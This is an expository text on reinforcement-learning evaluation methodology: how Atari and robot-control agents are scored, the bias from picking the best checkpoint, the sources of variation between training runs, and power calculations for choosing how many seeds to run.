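The four can disagree about which algorithm is better. Machado and colleagues trained DQN five times and Sarsa(λ), the simpler learner with hand-designed features, 24 times on Centipede, a shooting game. These are the average scores over the last 100 games before each of four points in training, rounded to the nearest hundred:

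| Frames of training | Sarsa(λ) | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 8,200 | 3,100 |
| 50 million | 13,000 | 2,300 |
| 100 million | 15,600 | 2,600 |
| 200 million | 1,200 | 2,800 |

Sarsa(λ) wins by 15,600 to 3,100 on the best of these four points. It also has the larger area under the curve, with an average of about 10,400 against 2,600 for DQN if the points are joined with straight lines. DQN wins by 2,800 to 1,200 on the last 100 games, and would presumably also win a test after training, since the test would use nearly the same weights. A few unlucky runs can't explain the collapse, because the standard deviation between the 24 Sarsa(λ) runs at the end was about 1,000, and a single run still scoring 15,000 would have raised it to nearly 3,000.

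A test after training measures only the agent's final performance, so an algorithm that masters a game in 20 million frames gets the same score as one that needs 190 million. Machado and colleagues add that an agent could explore and play badly throughout training, then switch to its best play for the test.

Scoring a run by its best checkpoint measures its peak and hides any later drop in performance. Liang, Machado and colleagues (2016), in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, plotted 24 runs of the same Sarsa(λ) learner on Up 'n Down, a driving game. Many runs improved steadily, then fell abruptly and never recovered. Liang and colleagues scored each run by playing 499 games with its final weights, and most runs had at some point in training been far above the average they reported. They compared these final-weight scores with DQN scores taken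 from its best checkpoint, and their median run still beat DQN in 21 of 49 games. They conclude that best-checkpoint scoring may have inflated DQN's results by an unknown amount.

The area under the curve is high for agents that learn quickly and play well for most of training. It hides a late collapse, as on Centipede, and can't distinguish steady progress from wild swings with the same average. Researchers still use it, particularly for claims about learning speed. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) compares a new variant of DQN with an established one on 57 Atari games and uses the area under the curve to count 47 wins for the new variant.

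Averaging the last *k* training episodes gives a higher score to an agent that is still playing well when training stops. The average leaves out better play from earlier in the run, and the agent's exploratory moves lower it.

Collapses as bad as the one on Centipede are rare. In Machado and colleagues' benchmark of 60 games, Sarsa(λ) scored lower at 200 million frames than at 100 million in 10% of the games, and the drop was statistically significant in three. DQN was less steady. Its score at 200 million frames was the highest of the four checkpoints in only 35 games, so scoring the best checkpoint would have raised its result in the other 25. None of its drops between 100 and 200 million frames was significant, but Machado and colleagues warn that five runs may be too few to detect one. Comparing only those two checkpoints also misses earlier drops. On Breakout, DQN averaged 75 points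 at 50 million frames, 58 at 100 million and 35 at 200 million.

### Why the best checkpoint scores too high

Even if an agent never gets worse, the best of many test results overstates its skill. Suppose that $n$ checkpoints are equally good, with the same true average score $\mu$, and that the experimenter tests each one on $m$ games. If single games scatter with standard deviation $\sigma$, each test result scatters around $\mu$ with standard deviation $s = \sigma/\sqrt{m}$. Assume that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The chance that one result falls below $\mu + sx$ is $\Phi(x)$, the area under the standard bell curve to the left of $x$. All $n$ results fall below that point with probability $\Phi(x)^n$. Differentiating gives the probability density of the largest result, and averaging over it gives the bias:

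$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{best result}\right] - \mu = s\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\; n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx = c_n\, s,$$

where $\varphi$ is the bell curve itself. For two checkpoints the integral is exactly $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, or 0.56. For larger $n$ it needs a computer. The last two columns below apply it to Breakout, where single games in the tests of Clary and colleagues scattered by about 100 points:

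| Checkpoints | $c_n$ | Points too high, 30 games per test | Points too high, 100 games per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 28 | 15 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 41 | 22 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 50 | 27 |

The bias grows slowly with the number of checkpoints, but it is already large when there are few. In practice, DQN's developers tested it every 4 million frames, which makes 50 checkpoints in a full run, and Nagarajan, White and Machado tested each of their agents 200 times. Real checkpoints are not equally good, so the weak early ones have no chance of being picked and the effective $n$ is smaller. Testing every checkpoint on games with the same random seeds would also reduce the bias, because their errors would tend to rise and fall together.

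The bias is proportional to $s$, so it does not cancel when two algorithms are scored the same way. If one algorithm's scores vary twice as much from game to game, its best checkpoint's score is inflated by twice as much. Best-checkpoint scoring therefore favours algorithms with more variable scores. Reporting the best of several training runs biases the result in the same way.

A similar error occurs in DQN's learning rule, which estimates the value of a situation by taking the highest of several noisy action values. Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) call the resulting overestimate the optimizer's curse, or maximisation bias. It occurs because the same estimates both select the best action and evaluate it. To reduce it, they train two sets of action values, one to select the action and the other to evaluate it. This reduced the overestimate in 42 of 57 games, compared with a method whose second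 set of values is only a delayed copy of the first.

Machado and colleagues advise using one round of test games to choose the checkpoint, then playing new games with it and reporting only the new scores. A lucky result in the first round then can't inflate the reported score. A greedy agent would repeat the same games in a deterministic environment, so it needs sticky actions or some other source of randomness for the second round to be new.

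A second evaluation leaves a different problem untouched. Suppose now that the checkpoints' true averages differ, with standard deviation $\tau$. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, the winning checkpoint's first result and its second result exceed the average checkpoint by

$$c_n\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2} \quad\text{(first)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad c_n\,\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}} \quad\text{(second)}.$$

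In the Breakout example with 50 checkpoints and 30 games per test, $s$ is about 18. If $\tau$ is also 18, the first result is 58 points above the average checkpoint and the second is 29 points above it. The chosen weights do play 29 points better than average, but a researcher finds them only by testing 50 checkpoints and keeping one, and the reported score does not show how the other 49 played. Less stable training makes $\tau$ larger, which increases the algorithm's gain from this selection.

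Scoring the best checkpoint is reasonable when the goal is a strong Breakout player, because someone who wanted one would save copies during training and keep the best. This is practical where test games take little time and computation, as in an emulator, and those games should count towards the total computation the method uses. The best checkpoint's score does not show that the algorithm reliably learns to play that well, which is how most readers interpret a score in a table.

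### How much the score moves between checkpoints

Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, measured how unsteady trained agents can be on two small tasks. In one, an agent on a 5×5 grid can cure a simulated patient by visiting certain cells in a set order. In the other, it controls the traffic lights on a road. Both tasks give at most one point per step for 100 steps, so no score can exceed 100. Corazza and colleagues compared their own method with two versions of DQN, one that sees the last four observations and one that sees only the current one. Every 1,000 training steps, they paused and had the greedy policy play 50 test games, with the same random seeds each time.

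For each of 50 training runs, they took the standard deviation of the score over the last 20 of 501 checkpoints. In the median run it was between 5.1 and 21.0 points for DQN, depending on the version and the task, and at most 0.6 for their own method. On the grid, 39 of the 50 runs of the four-observation DQN fell at least once within those 20 checkpoints from completing the sequence in at least 90% of the test games to completing it in 20% or fewer. With 50 games per test, a drop that large must come from changes in the weights, so chance in the test games can't account for all of the variation.

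These tasks are far simpler than Atari games, and the networks are small, so the figures do not carry over directly. The comparison with the paper's own method is also confounded, because DQN learned at a constant rate until the end, while the paper's method stores its values in a table and shrinks its learning rate as it goes. The swings are still large enough to affect how an experimenter should score DQN. Over 20 checkpoints $c_n$ is 1.87, so in a run with a standard deviation of 21 the best checkpoint would score about 39 points above the average, and most of that lead would remain in a second evaluation.

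The final checkpoint is also a poor choice for such a run, because its score is a single draw from the same wide spread. Corazza and colleagues reported a moving average of each run's learning curve over roughly the last ten checkpoints. When they scored each run by its final checkpoint alone, their method still beat the four-observation DQN on both tasks, but the DQN runs' scores spread more widely. Averaging over several late checkpoints takes little extra computation, since the experimenter has usually tested them already for the learning curve.

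### Scoring the agent while it learns

Machado and colleagues recommend the last of their four practices, averaging recent training episodes, because they want agents that keep improving as they gain experience. An agent scores well this way only if it plays well while it learns, and a good checkpoint from earlier in the run doesn't raise an unstable agent's score. The experimenter also doesn't need to run a test phase.

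In their benchmark, they average each run's scores over the last 100 games up to and including the one in which it reaches 10, 50, 100 or 200 million frames, then average over training runs. Someone who can run only 50 million frames can therefore compare with their results at that point, using a quarter of the computation of a 200-million-frame run. The choice of point can change the result of a comparison: at 10 million frames DQN outscored Sarsa(λ) in fewer than 20% of the 60 games, but by 100 million the two were about level.

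With a limit of five minutes per game, a hundred games last at most 1.8 million frames. That is under 1% of training after 200 million frames but up to 18% after 10 million. At that earlier point, the score of an agent that is improving fast includes games it played when it was weaker. If an agent survives longer, its score is also averaged over more frames, and so over more versions of its weights.

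The main objection to scoring training episodes is that the agent's exploration becomes part of its score. Machado and colleagues set DQN's final exploration rate to ε = 0.01 because they had no test phase. A five-minute game at their settings contains 3,600 decisions, so about 36 of them are random. Random moves at that rate badly hurt Elfwing and colleagues' Asteroids agent, which had not trained with them. Agents that trained with random moves probably cope better, but two algorithms with equally good networks and different exploration rates would still get different scores.

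A separate test phase removes most of this effect, and for DQN it also matches the greedy play whose returns the action values estimate. Machado and colleagues reply that ε-greedy policies tend to outscore greedy ones in Atari games, so turning exploration off doesn't necessarily help. Elfwing's results show the opposite for three games. The likely explanation is that a very small amount of randomness frees a stuck agent, while a larger amount mostly adds mistakes. Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) test with ε = 0.001, a tenth of the rate Machado and colleagues use in training. They give the example of a greedy Breakout agent that gets stuck because it never presses fire.

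Machado co-wrote both papers. The 2025 paper keeps the sticky actions, the full set of joystick actions and the game-over rule that he and his colleagues had proposed, but it goes back to separate testing. One reason is that it measures how far the action values exceed the scores that greedy play earns, and scores that include exploratory moves would distort that measurement. A test phase of 125,000 decisions follows every 250,000 decisions of training, so the 200 phases add 100 million frames to a run of 200 million. Test frames take less computation than training frames, though, because the network doesn't learn from them.

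The right practice depends mainly on whether a paper claims that an algorithm learns stably or that it produces a good player. A score from the last training games supports the first claim, and a test of the final weights with little or no exploration supports the second, so a paper that makes both claims needs both scores.

### How many games, and what ends one

The number of test games varies a lot between papers. DQN's published scores are averages over 30 games, while Machado and colleagues use 100 and Liang and colleagues used 499. If single games scatter by 100 points, as on Breakout, the standard error for one agent is 18 points with 30 games, 10 with 100 and 4.5 with 499. Going from 100 to 499 games rarely helps much, because the variation between training runs remains. Liang and colleagues' learner averaged 46.7 on Breakout over 24 runs, with a standard deviation of 45.7 between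 runs, so playing 499 games gave them precise scores for 24 very different agents.

Some experimenters fix the amount of play instead of the number of games. Each test phase in Nagarajan, White and Machado fits many short games, but only four complete ones if the agent survives to the 30-minute limit every time, so the best agents in long games get the noisiest scores. The end of the phase also usually interrupts a game. Nagarajan, White and Machado discard that game when they measure overestimation. Applying the same rule to scores would slightly bias them against long games, which are the most likely to be interrupted.

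The first Atari experiments had the reverse problem in training, because training ran for a fixed number of episodes. In many games a better player survives longer, so an agent that learned early received more training data than a slow one, and the gap between them widened. Fixing the number of frames instead avoids this, but the number of decisions the agent makes still depends on how many frames each action lasts.

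A time limit on each episode often makes no difference for agents of DQN's strength. Across more than a thousand training runs, Nagarajan, White and Machado found that no test episode reached the 30-minute limit in 37 of the 57 games, and only one or two did in four others. In Montezuma's Revenge, their agents sometimes survived the full half hour without scoring, so the limit made no difference there either. Stronger agents survive longer and would reach the limit in more games.

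If training episodes end at each lost life, the scores recorded during training are for single lives rather than whole games. Breakout gives the player five lives, so an average over the last 100 training episodes would be roughly a fifth of the whole-game score unless the experimenter first adds up the lives of each game. The rule may also change which games an algorithm is good at. Liang and colleagues noticed that their learner, which trained without this rule, beat DQN in several games where dying is easy. They suggest that DQN may have done worse in those games because its training episodes ended at each lost life, but they did not test this.

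*AtariBench* (November 2026) drops the whole game as the unit of scoring. Its developers give each vision-language model ten runs of exactly 30 seconds on each of 20 games, and restart the game at once if the model loses early. The game pauses while the model thinks, so slow models lose no playing time. The developers had started with ordinary games played until the last life, and changed because the length of play depended on the model's strategy and added variance. They compared the two rules using Gemini 2.5 Flash:

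| Game | Rule | Runs | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demon Attack | Until game over | 30 | 70.0 | 36.3 |
| Demon Attack | Fixed 30 seconds | 10 | 41.0 | 13.7 |
| Phoenix | Until game over | 30 | 171.3 | 106.6 |
| Phoenix | Fixed 30 seconds | 10 | 198.0 | 86.6 |

The drop in spread on Demon Attack is too large to be chance. Part of it comes from the lower scores, but the spread also fell from 52% to 33% of the mean. The difference on Phoenix is too small to establish with ten runs.

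The developers also worried that a prompt could change the score by changing how cautiously a model plays. When they added a warning to the Phoenix prompt that avoiding bombs was the top priority, Gemini 2.5 Flash's average under the old rule rose from 177.9 to 195.4. This is weak evidence, because the 17.5-point gain is smaller than the standard error of 19.5 on the 30-run Phoenix average in the table. With the same warning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned about survival less often, and its score barely changed.

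A fixed window measures how fast a player collects points but mostly not how long it can stay alive, since a model that loses starts again. The player also can't reach the later stages of a game. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average of 4.5 points on Breakout in 30 seconds therefore can't be meaningfully compared with the professional player's 31.8 from whole games. To compare the models with conventional agents, *AtariBench* also ran publicly released game-specific agents under the 30-second rule. Those agents ranked first in 14 of the 16 games that had trained weights available.

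## How many training runs to report

Machado and colleagues point out that DQN's first results came from a single training run per game. Five runs later became common, and some papers use only three, but the number needed depends on how much the runs differ.

### What makes two runs differ

Nagarajan and colleagues measured how much each source of randomness in DQN's training contributes to variation between runs. They gave each source its own seeded random-number generator, or switched the randomness off, until repeated runs produced identical weights. Then they varied one source at a time and held the rest fixed. They trained five agents per condition on Breakout for 20 million steps and tested each on 100 games with greedy play.

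| What varied between the five runs | Mean final score | Standard deviation | As a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0 | 0% |
| Order of stored experience | 132.8 | 8.9 | 7% |
| Graphics-card arithmetic | 126.5 | 15.7 | 12% |
| Exploratory moves | 126.9 | 21.4 | 17% |
| Game randomness (sticky actions) | 29.0 | 10.9 | 38% |
| Initial weights | 108.6 | 47.4 | 44% |

The arithmetic result is the most surprising, because those five runs had identical seeds. Computers round the numbers they store, so the total of a long list depends very slightly on the order of addition. A graphics card adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that can change. The five agents made the same moves for tens of thousands of steps, until the rounding differences grew large enough to change an action. After that, the agents learned from different games.

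Sticky actions made the runs diverge almost immediately. The agents still made the same exploratory moves at the same steps, but in different situations, so sharing the exploration seed no longer kept the runs similar. The 38% figure is high mainly because the mean score was low. In points, the spread was smaller than the spread from arithmetic differences alone.

With five runs per condition, the ranking of the five sources of variation is uncertain. Nagarajan and colleagues could not show that initial weights matter more than exploration, and the gap between initial weights and arithmetic was significant only at the 10% level. When they scored each run by its best checkpoint, the order of stored experience went from having the smallest standard deviation to having the largest, 33 points, because one agent briefly scored over 200. The experiment does show that any one source is enough to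 make runs differ.

Nagarajan and colleagues controlled every source of randomness and still got different learning curves when they ran their code on two computers with different graphics cards and software versions. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, recommends seeding and recording every source of randomness but still running several seeds, because exact repetition on graphics cards is often impractical.

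### Why more test games cannot replace more runs

Suppose an experimenter makes $n$ training runs and plays $m$ test games with each. The score of game $j$ in run $i$ is

$$S_{ij} = \mu + a_i + e_{ij},$$

where $\mu$ is the algorithm's true average, $a_i$ is how far run $i$'s agent lies above or below it, and $e_{ij}$ is the luck of a single game. Let $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{episode}}$ be the standard deviations of $a_i$ and $e_{ij}$. Averaging over all the games averages $n$ values of $a_i$ and $nm$ values of $e_{ij}$, so

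$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar S) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2}{nm}.$$

More test games shrink only the second term. However large $m$ becomes, the variance never falls below $\sigma_{\text{run}}^2/n$. As an illustration, take $\sigma_{\text{episode}} = 100$, about the spread of single Breakout games in the tests of Clary and colleagues, and $\sigma_{\text{run}} = 50$, close to Nagarajan's figure for initial weights:

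| Runs | Test games per run | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 51 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 50 |
| 5 | 100 | 23 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 22 |
| 20 | 100 | 11 |

The same formula gives a sensible number of test games. If a training run costs $C$ frames and a test game costs $c$, the experimenter's total cost is $n(C + cm)$. For a fixed total, the variance is lowest when

$$m = \frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}}{\sigma_{\text{run}}}\sqrt{\frac{C}{c}}.$$

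With 200 million training frames and five-minute test games of 18,000 frames, the variance is lowest at about 210 test games per run, but anything from 100 to 500 games keeps it within 2% of the minimum. Any remaining computation is better used for more training runs.

A common mistake is to treat all $nm$ games as independent, as Clary and colleagues apparently did for their Breakout standard error of 3.2 points. If their ten agents' true averages differed with a standard deviation of 50, the correct standard error would be about 16. The safe method is to average each run's scores and divide the standard deviation of the $n$ averages by $\sqrt n$. This accounts for variation between runs and between games without having to separate them.

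An experimenter who wants to separate the two sources of variation can estimate $\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2$ from the spread of episode scores within each run, then subtract $\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2/m$ from the variance of the run averages to get $\sigma_{\text{run}}^2$. Clary and colleagues found two clusters of scores on both Space Invaders and Q\*bert, but the clusters had different sources. On Space Invaders, they appeared only in the pooled scores of all the agents, so they came from differences between runs. On Q\*bert, they appeared within the scores of individual A2C agents, so an agent with the same weights sometimes played well and sometimes badly.

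### Ten identical runs that looked like two algorithms

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues gave an early warning about small numbers of runs. They ran TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated robot that learns to run, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average learning curve. The curves looked like those of two different algorithms, and a significance test comparing the groups gave $p = 0.0016$.

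Henderson and colleagues' comparison of two groups of five runs shows that five runs can be misleading, but not how often. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and about six of those splits will look significant at the 5% level whatever the scores are. Henderson and colleagues don't explain how they chose their split. Their test also averages results along the whole learning curve, so the $p$-value does not apply to the final scores.

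Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, measured how often statistical tests find a difference between groups of runs of the same algorithm. In their first example, two groups of five runs of the same code, DDPG on HalfCheetah, differed with $p = 0.031$. They then took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly drew two random groups of the same size, and counted how often a test declared the groups different. For a test with a 5% error rate, this should happen 5% of the time. With five runs per group, it happened slightly more often than that with Welch's t-test, which compares two means without assuming equal spreads. It happened about 10% of the time with a test based on bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the runs. They advise against the bootstrap test with fewer than 20 runs.

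### Calculating the number of runs

When comparing two agents, researchers conventionally accept a 5% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist and a 20% chance of missing one that does. A power analysis calculates how many runs are needed to meet both limits.

Suppose both agents have run scores with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the experimenter makes $n$ runs of each. The difference between the two averages then has standard error

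$$\text{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{2/n}.$$

To keep false differences to 5%, the experimenter announces a difference only when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 SE. If the true gap is $\Delta$, observed gaps scatter around $\Delta$, and 80% of them lie above $\Delta - 0.84\,\text{SE}$. That point must therefore be at 1.96 SE or higher, which requires $\Delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\text{SE}$. Solving for $n$ gives

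$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \quad\text{runs per agent.}$$

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many runs. If the agents have different standard deviations, $\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2$ replaces $2\sigma^2$. Because the formula uses the normal distribution, it slightly underestimates the number of runs needed when $n$ is small, and adding a run or two corrects this.

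Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG, one that explores by adding noise to its actions and one that adds noise to its weights. Five runs of each gave averages of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. The difference was not significant ($p = 0.1$). They calculated that five runs would miss a real gap of that size 51% of the time, and ten runs 19% of the time. The formula above gives 12 runs because it covers a difference in either direction, while their calculation covers only an improvement. They then compared ten runs of each version and found a clear difference ($p = 0.0037$).

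DQN's results in Machado and colleagues' benchmark show how large the number can get. On Seaquest, DQN averaged 1,486 after 200 million frames, with a standard deviation of 741 over five runs. A 20% improvement is 297 points, so

$$n \approx 15.7 \times \left(\frac{741}{297}\right)^2 \approx 98 \text{ runs per agent.}$$

Roughly 100 runs, at 38 days of game time each, add up to about ten years of play for each agent on one game. With five runs per agent, the gap between two agents must be about two standard deviations, or 1,500 points, for an experimenter to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A new algorithm would have to double DQN's score to produce a gap that large.

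Freeway, by contrast, needs few runs. DQN scored 33.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, so the formula gives a small fraction of one run to detect a 20% difference. The experimenter still needs at least two runs to measure any spread. Detecting even a 1% difference would take only 13 runs per agent.

These numbers change during training. The table applies the formula for a 20% difference to DQN's scores on five games at two points in the benchmark, with standard deviations in brackets:

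| Game | Score at 10 million frames | Runs needed | Score at 200 million frames | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 1,733 (315) | 13 | 2,867 (1,355) | 88 |
| Beam Rider | 694 (111) | 11 | 5,701 (363) | 2 |
| Freeway | 13.8 (8.1) | 136 | 33.0 (0.3) | 2 |
| Seaquest | 312 (37) | 6 | 1,486 (741) | 98 |
| Space Invaders | 212 (15) | 2 | 824 (335) | 65 |

Freeway needs the most runs early in training, probably because some agents had learned to cross the road by then and others had not. On Seaquest, the runs were similar at first and diverged later. A fixed rule such as "five runs per game" therefore requires more runs than necessary in some of these cases and far too few in others.

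### Why three runs give an unreliable spread

The Seaquest figure of 98 runs is itself very uncertain, because the standard deviation in the formula comes from only five runs. If scores follow a bell curve, the chance that three runs produce a standard deviation below a fraction $f$ of the true one is

$$1 - e^{-f^2}.$$

For $f = 0.5$ this is 22%, so more than one experiment in five with three runs understates the spread by at least half. The range in the table below covers the true standard deviation in 95% of experiments, as a multiple of the measured one:

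| Runs | Range for the true standard deviation | Chance of measuring less than half of it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 times | 22% |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 times | 9% |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 times | 1% |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 times | below 0.1% |

The number of runs needed depends on the square of the standard deviation, which widens the range further. For Seaquest, it could be from about 35 to 800 runs per agent.

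Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) could observe this directly because *CRAX*, their set of simulated robot tasks, runs entirely on a graphics card. Their whole evaluation, hundreds of training runs, took two weeks on a single card. In each task, an agent earns reward while keeping a safety cost below a limit. They trained eight algorithms with 20 seeds each on eight tasks and tracked the 95% confidence interval of the final score as they added seeds. The interval extended about 90% of the mean to either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five.

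However, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 on two tasks: Reacher Reach, where a two-jointed arm reaches for a target, and Point Push, where the agent pushes a block to a goal. Tomilin and colleagues explain that the first three runs happened to agree and the next 17 gave different results. If scores are normally distributed and the intervals properly account for small samples, the three-seed interval should be the narrower one only 3 or 4% of the time for any one algorithm. Occasional failures make this much more likely. If one run in ten fails to learn, three runs will include no failure 73% of the time, and the reader cannot tell from their narrow interval that some runs fail.

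Tomilin and colleagues conclude that running more than five seeds helps little on most tasks, and they use ten. That is reasonable for the easy tasks, where ten seeds give an interval of about 5% either way. On Point Push and two of the locomotion tasks, the interval with ten seeds was still about 30% either way, too wide to separate two algorithms that differ by 20%. More seeds would help most on those tasks.

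### Separating runs, maps and evaluation noise

*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) provides the most detailed measurement of these sources of chance. In its task, an agent on a seven-by-seven grid sees only the part in front of it and has 32 steps to pick up a red ball. One agent used an LSTM, a network that carries information from step to step, and the other used an MLP, which reacts only to what it currently sees. Reveron-Fonseca fixed the plan beforehand and trained both agents with A2C on the same 30 seeds, for 60 runs in total. The whole experiment took about six and a half hours on a laptop processor. Repeating six of the runs reproduced their weights exactly, which is easier without a graphics card.

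Each finished agent played once on each of 64 test maps, with sampled actions. On average, LSTM agents succeeded on 84.0% of the maps and MLP agents on 58.9%. The LSTM scored higher on 29 of the 30 seeds and tied on the other. Reveron-Fonseca then replayed every saved checkpoint three more times, sampling actions with new random numbers. The averages barely changed, but individual agents' scores did. The correlation between agents' scores in two replays was 0.81 for the LSTM and 0.70 for the MLP.

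With these replays Reveron-Fonseca could split each result into its parts. For seed $s$, map $m$ and replay $r$, the model is

$$y_{smr} = \mu + a_s + b_m + (ab)_{sm} + e_{smr}.$$

Here $a_s$ is the effect of the training run, $b_m$ is how easy the map is for everyone, $(ab)_{sm}$ captures a run that does unusually well or badly on a particular map, and $e_{smr}$ is evaluation noise. When both agents play the same maps, $b_m$ cancels out of the comparison. The variance of the gap for one seed, over $n_m$ maps and $n_r$ replays, is then

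$$V = \sigma_{\text{seed}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}\times\text{map}}^2}{n_m} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{n_m n_r},$$

and the power formula becomes $n = (1.96+0.84)^2\,V/\Delta^2$, with no factor of 2 because $V$ already describes a difference between two agents.

Evaluation noise made up 16% of the variance between LSTM runs, 37% between MLP runs and 25% of the variance in the gap. Most of the variation in final success therefore came from differences between the trained agents, which more replays could not remove. Evaluation noise had a much larger effect on the yes/no verdict on whether an LSTM run had "acquired" the task, making up 76% of the variance. A run passed if two consecutive tests during training reached 75% success and it met two further conditions about beating the agent's starting score and random play. Of the 30 LSTM runs, 26 passed, and no MLP run did. Replaying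 the same checkpoints changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 LSTM runs.

These are the numbers of seeds that each measure needs, with one test per run except in the last column:

| Measure | 5-point gap | 10-point gap | 20-point gap | 10-point gap, three tests per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final success | 43 | 11 | 3 | 9 |
| Average success over training | 9 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Acquired, yes or no | 369 | 93 | 24 | 46 |

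The verdict needs so many seeds because a pass/fail result varies a lot between runs. If 87% of runs pass, its standard deviation is about 34 percentage points, compared with 8.7 for the LSTM's success rate.

The rows are not quite comparable because a 10-point gap means something different in each. The same two agents differed by 25 points in final success, by 6 points in average success over training and by 87 points in the share of runs that acquired the task. For gaps of those sizes, the formula gives two seeds for final success, six or seven for the training average and two for the verdict on whether a run acquired the task. The verdict is a bad measure when agents are close to the pass mark, but it works well when one agent nearly always passes and the other never does.

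Claims about new maps can require more maps as well as more training runs. Reveron-Fonseca calculates that estimating the gap to within 5 points either way takes 21 seeds if the claim covers only the fixed set of maps, and 178 if it covers maps in general. With 64 maps, no number of seeds would be enough to estimate the MLP's own success rate on maps in general that accurately, because the number of maps limits the accuracy, just as the number of runs does when an experimenter adds only test games.

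Reveron-Fonseca then made 128 more runs to find the cause of the reliable 25-point gap. Episodes end after 32 steps and the reward shrinks with time, so it helps to know how many steps have passed, which the LSTM can count but the MLP cannot. On 64 maps that no agent had seen, the LSTM succeeded 95.0% of the time and an MLP of the same size 65.1%. When the MLP also received the step number, it reached 91.7%, so most of the apparent advantage of memory came from knowing the time. Thirty seeds had shown that the gap was not luck, but more seeds of the same two agents could not have revealed its cause.

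The variance shares come from one task, one algorithm and very small networks, so they don't apply to Atari. The same method can be used there, and it needs only saved checkpoints and some extra test games.

### Pairing runs by seed

Both of Reveron-Fonseca's agents trained on the same 30 seeds, so the analysis could compare them seed by seed. Corazza and colleagues did the same with 50 seeds and reported the mean of the 50 differences between runs with the same seed number. Pairing aims to cancel luck that both agents share. If the scores of agents A and B on the same seed have covariance $\sigma_{AB}$, the mean difference over $n$ seeds has variance

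$$\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\sigma_{AB}}{n} \text{ (paired)} \qquad\text{against}\qquad \frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{n} \text{ (independent seeds)}.$$

*FlowCred* (2026), a paper on training video generators, gives a short proof that when two agents' scores have equal standard deviations and correlation $\rho$, pairing their runs multiplies the number of runs needed by $1-\rho$. A correlation of 0.5 halves the number of runs, and a negative correlation increases it.

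It is uncertain how often trained agents have such a correlation. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), which studies a simulated economy, argues that outcomes under different policies often correlate positively when they share a seed. Reveron-Fonseca's figures suggest almost no correlation. The two agents' scores had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points, so if the runs were unrelated, the differences between paired scores would have a standard deviation of 12.0. The published seed counts imply about 11.6, so pairing reduced the spread only slightly.

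Nagarajan's experiment suggests why. Two runs with the same seed stay alike only until their experience diverges. With sticky actions, that happened almost immediately, even between copies of the same algorithm. Different algorithms diverge even sooner, and networks of different shapes can't start from the same weights. Pairing probably helps most when the seed also fixes something that lasts throughout training, such as the set of levels an agent trains on.

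Using the same seeds for every agent is harmless, but a paired analysis can be slightly less precise. With five seeds, it estimates the spread from five differences instead of ten scores, so if the agents' scores are unrelated, its 95% interval is about 20% wider on average. Experimenters should choose between a paired and an unpaired analysis before seeing the results.

### Setting the number with a pilot

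The power formula needs a standard deviation, which an experimenter usually estimates from a small preliminary experiment, or pilot. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* suggests about ten seeds for the pilot, while Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20. They show that five can be too few. If the true standard deviation is 1 and the gap of interest is 0.9, the experimenter needs 17 runs per agent. But with only mild bad luck, a pilot of five runs gives a standard deviation of 0.6, and the experimenter would then calculate that seven runs are enough. With seven runs, the chance of detecting the gap is about 50%.

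A simple protection is to increase the measured standard deviation before using it. Multiplying by 1.3 after a pilot of ten runs, or by 1.2 after one of 20, makes the planned number large enough about 80% of the time. The procedure is then:

1. Choose the smallest gap that would matter, before training anything.
2. Train the pilot runs of both agents and test each one on 100 games or more.
3. Calculate the standard deviation of the run averages, multiply it by the factor above, and put it into the formula. If ten pilot runs give 300 points and the gap of interest is 250, the formula asks for 23 runs per agent without the correction and 39 with it.
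4. Make all the planned runs before comparing the agents. An experimenter who tests for a difference at five equally spaced points and stops at the first significant result will find a false difference about 14% of the time instead of 5%.

If an agent sometimes fails completely, its scores don't follow a bell curve, so choosing the number of runs takes more care. Henderson and colleagues suggest a method that doesn't assume one. The experimenter multiplies the scores from a pilot experiment by 1.25 to imitate an improvement, draws many random samples from the original and the improved scores, and counts how often a statistical test finds the difference. A low count means that the experiment needs more runs. In their experiments, five runs of TRPO were enough on Hopper, a one-legged robot, while less stable combinations of algorithm and task needed more. But the method can only reuse scores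 that the pilot contains. If one run in ten fails, a pilot of five runs has a 59% chance of containing no failure, and a pilot of 20 has a 12% chance.

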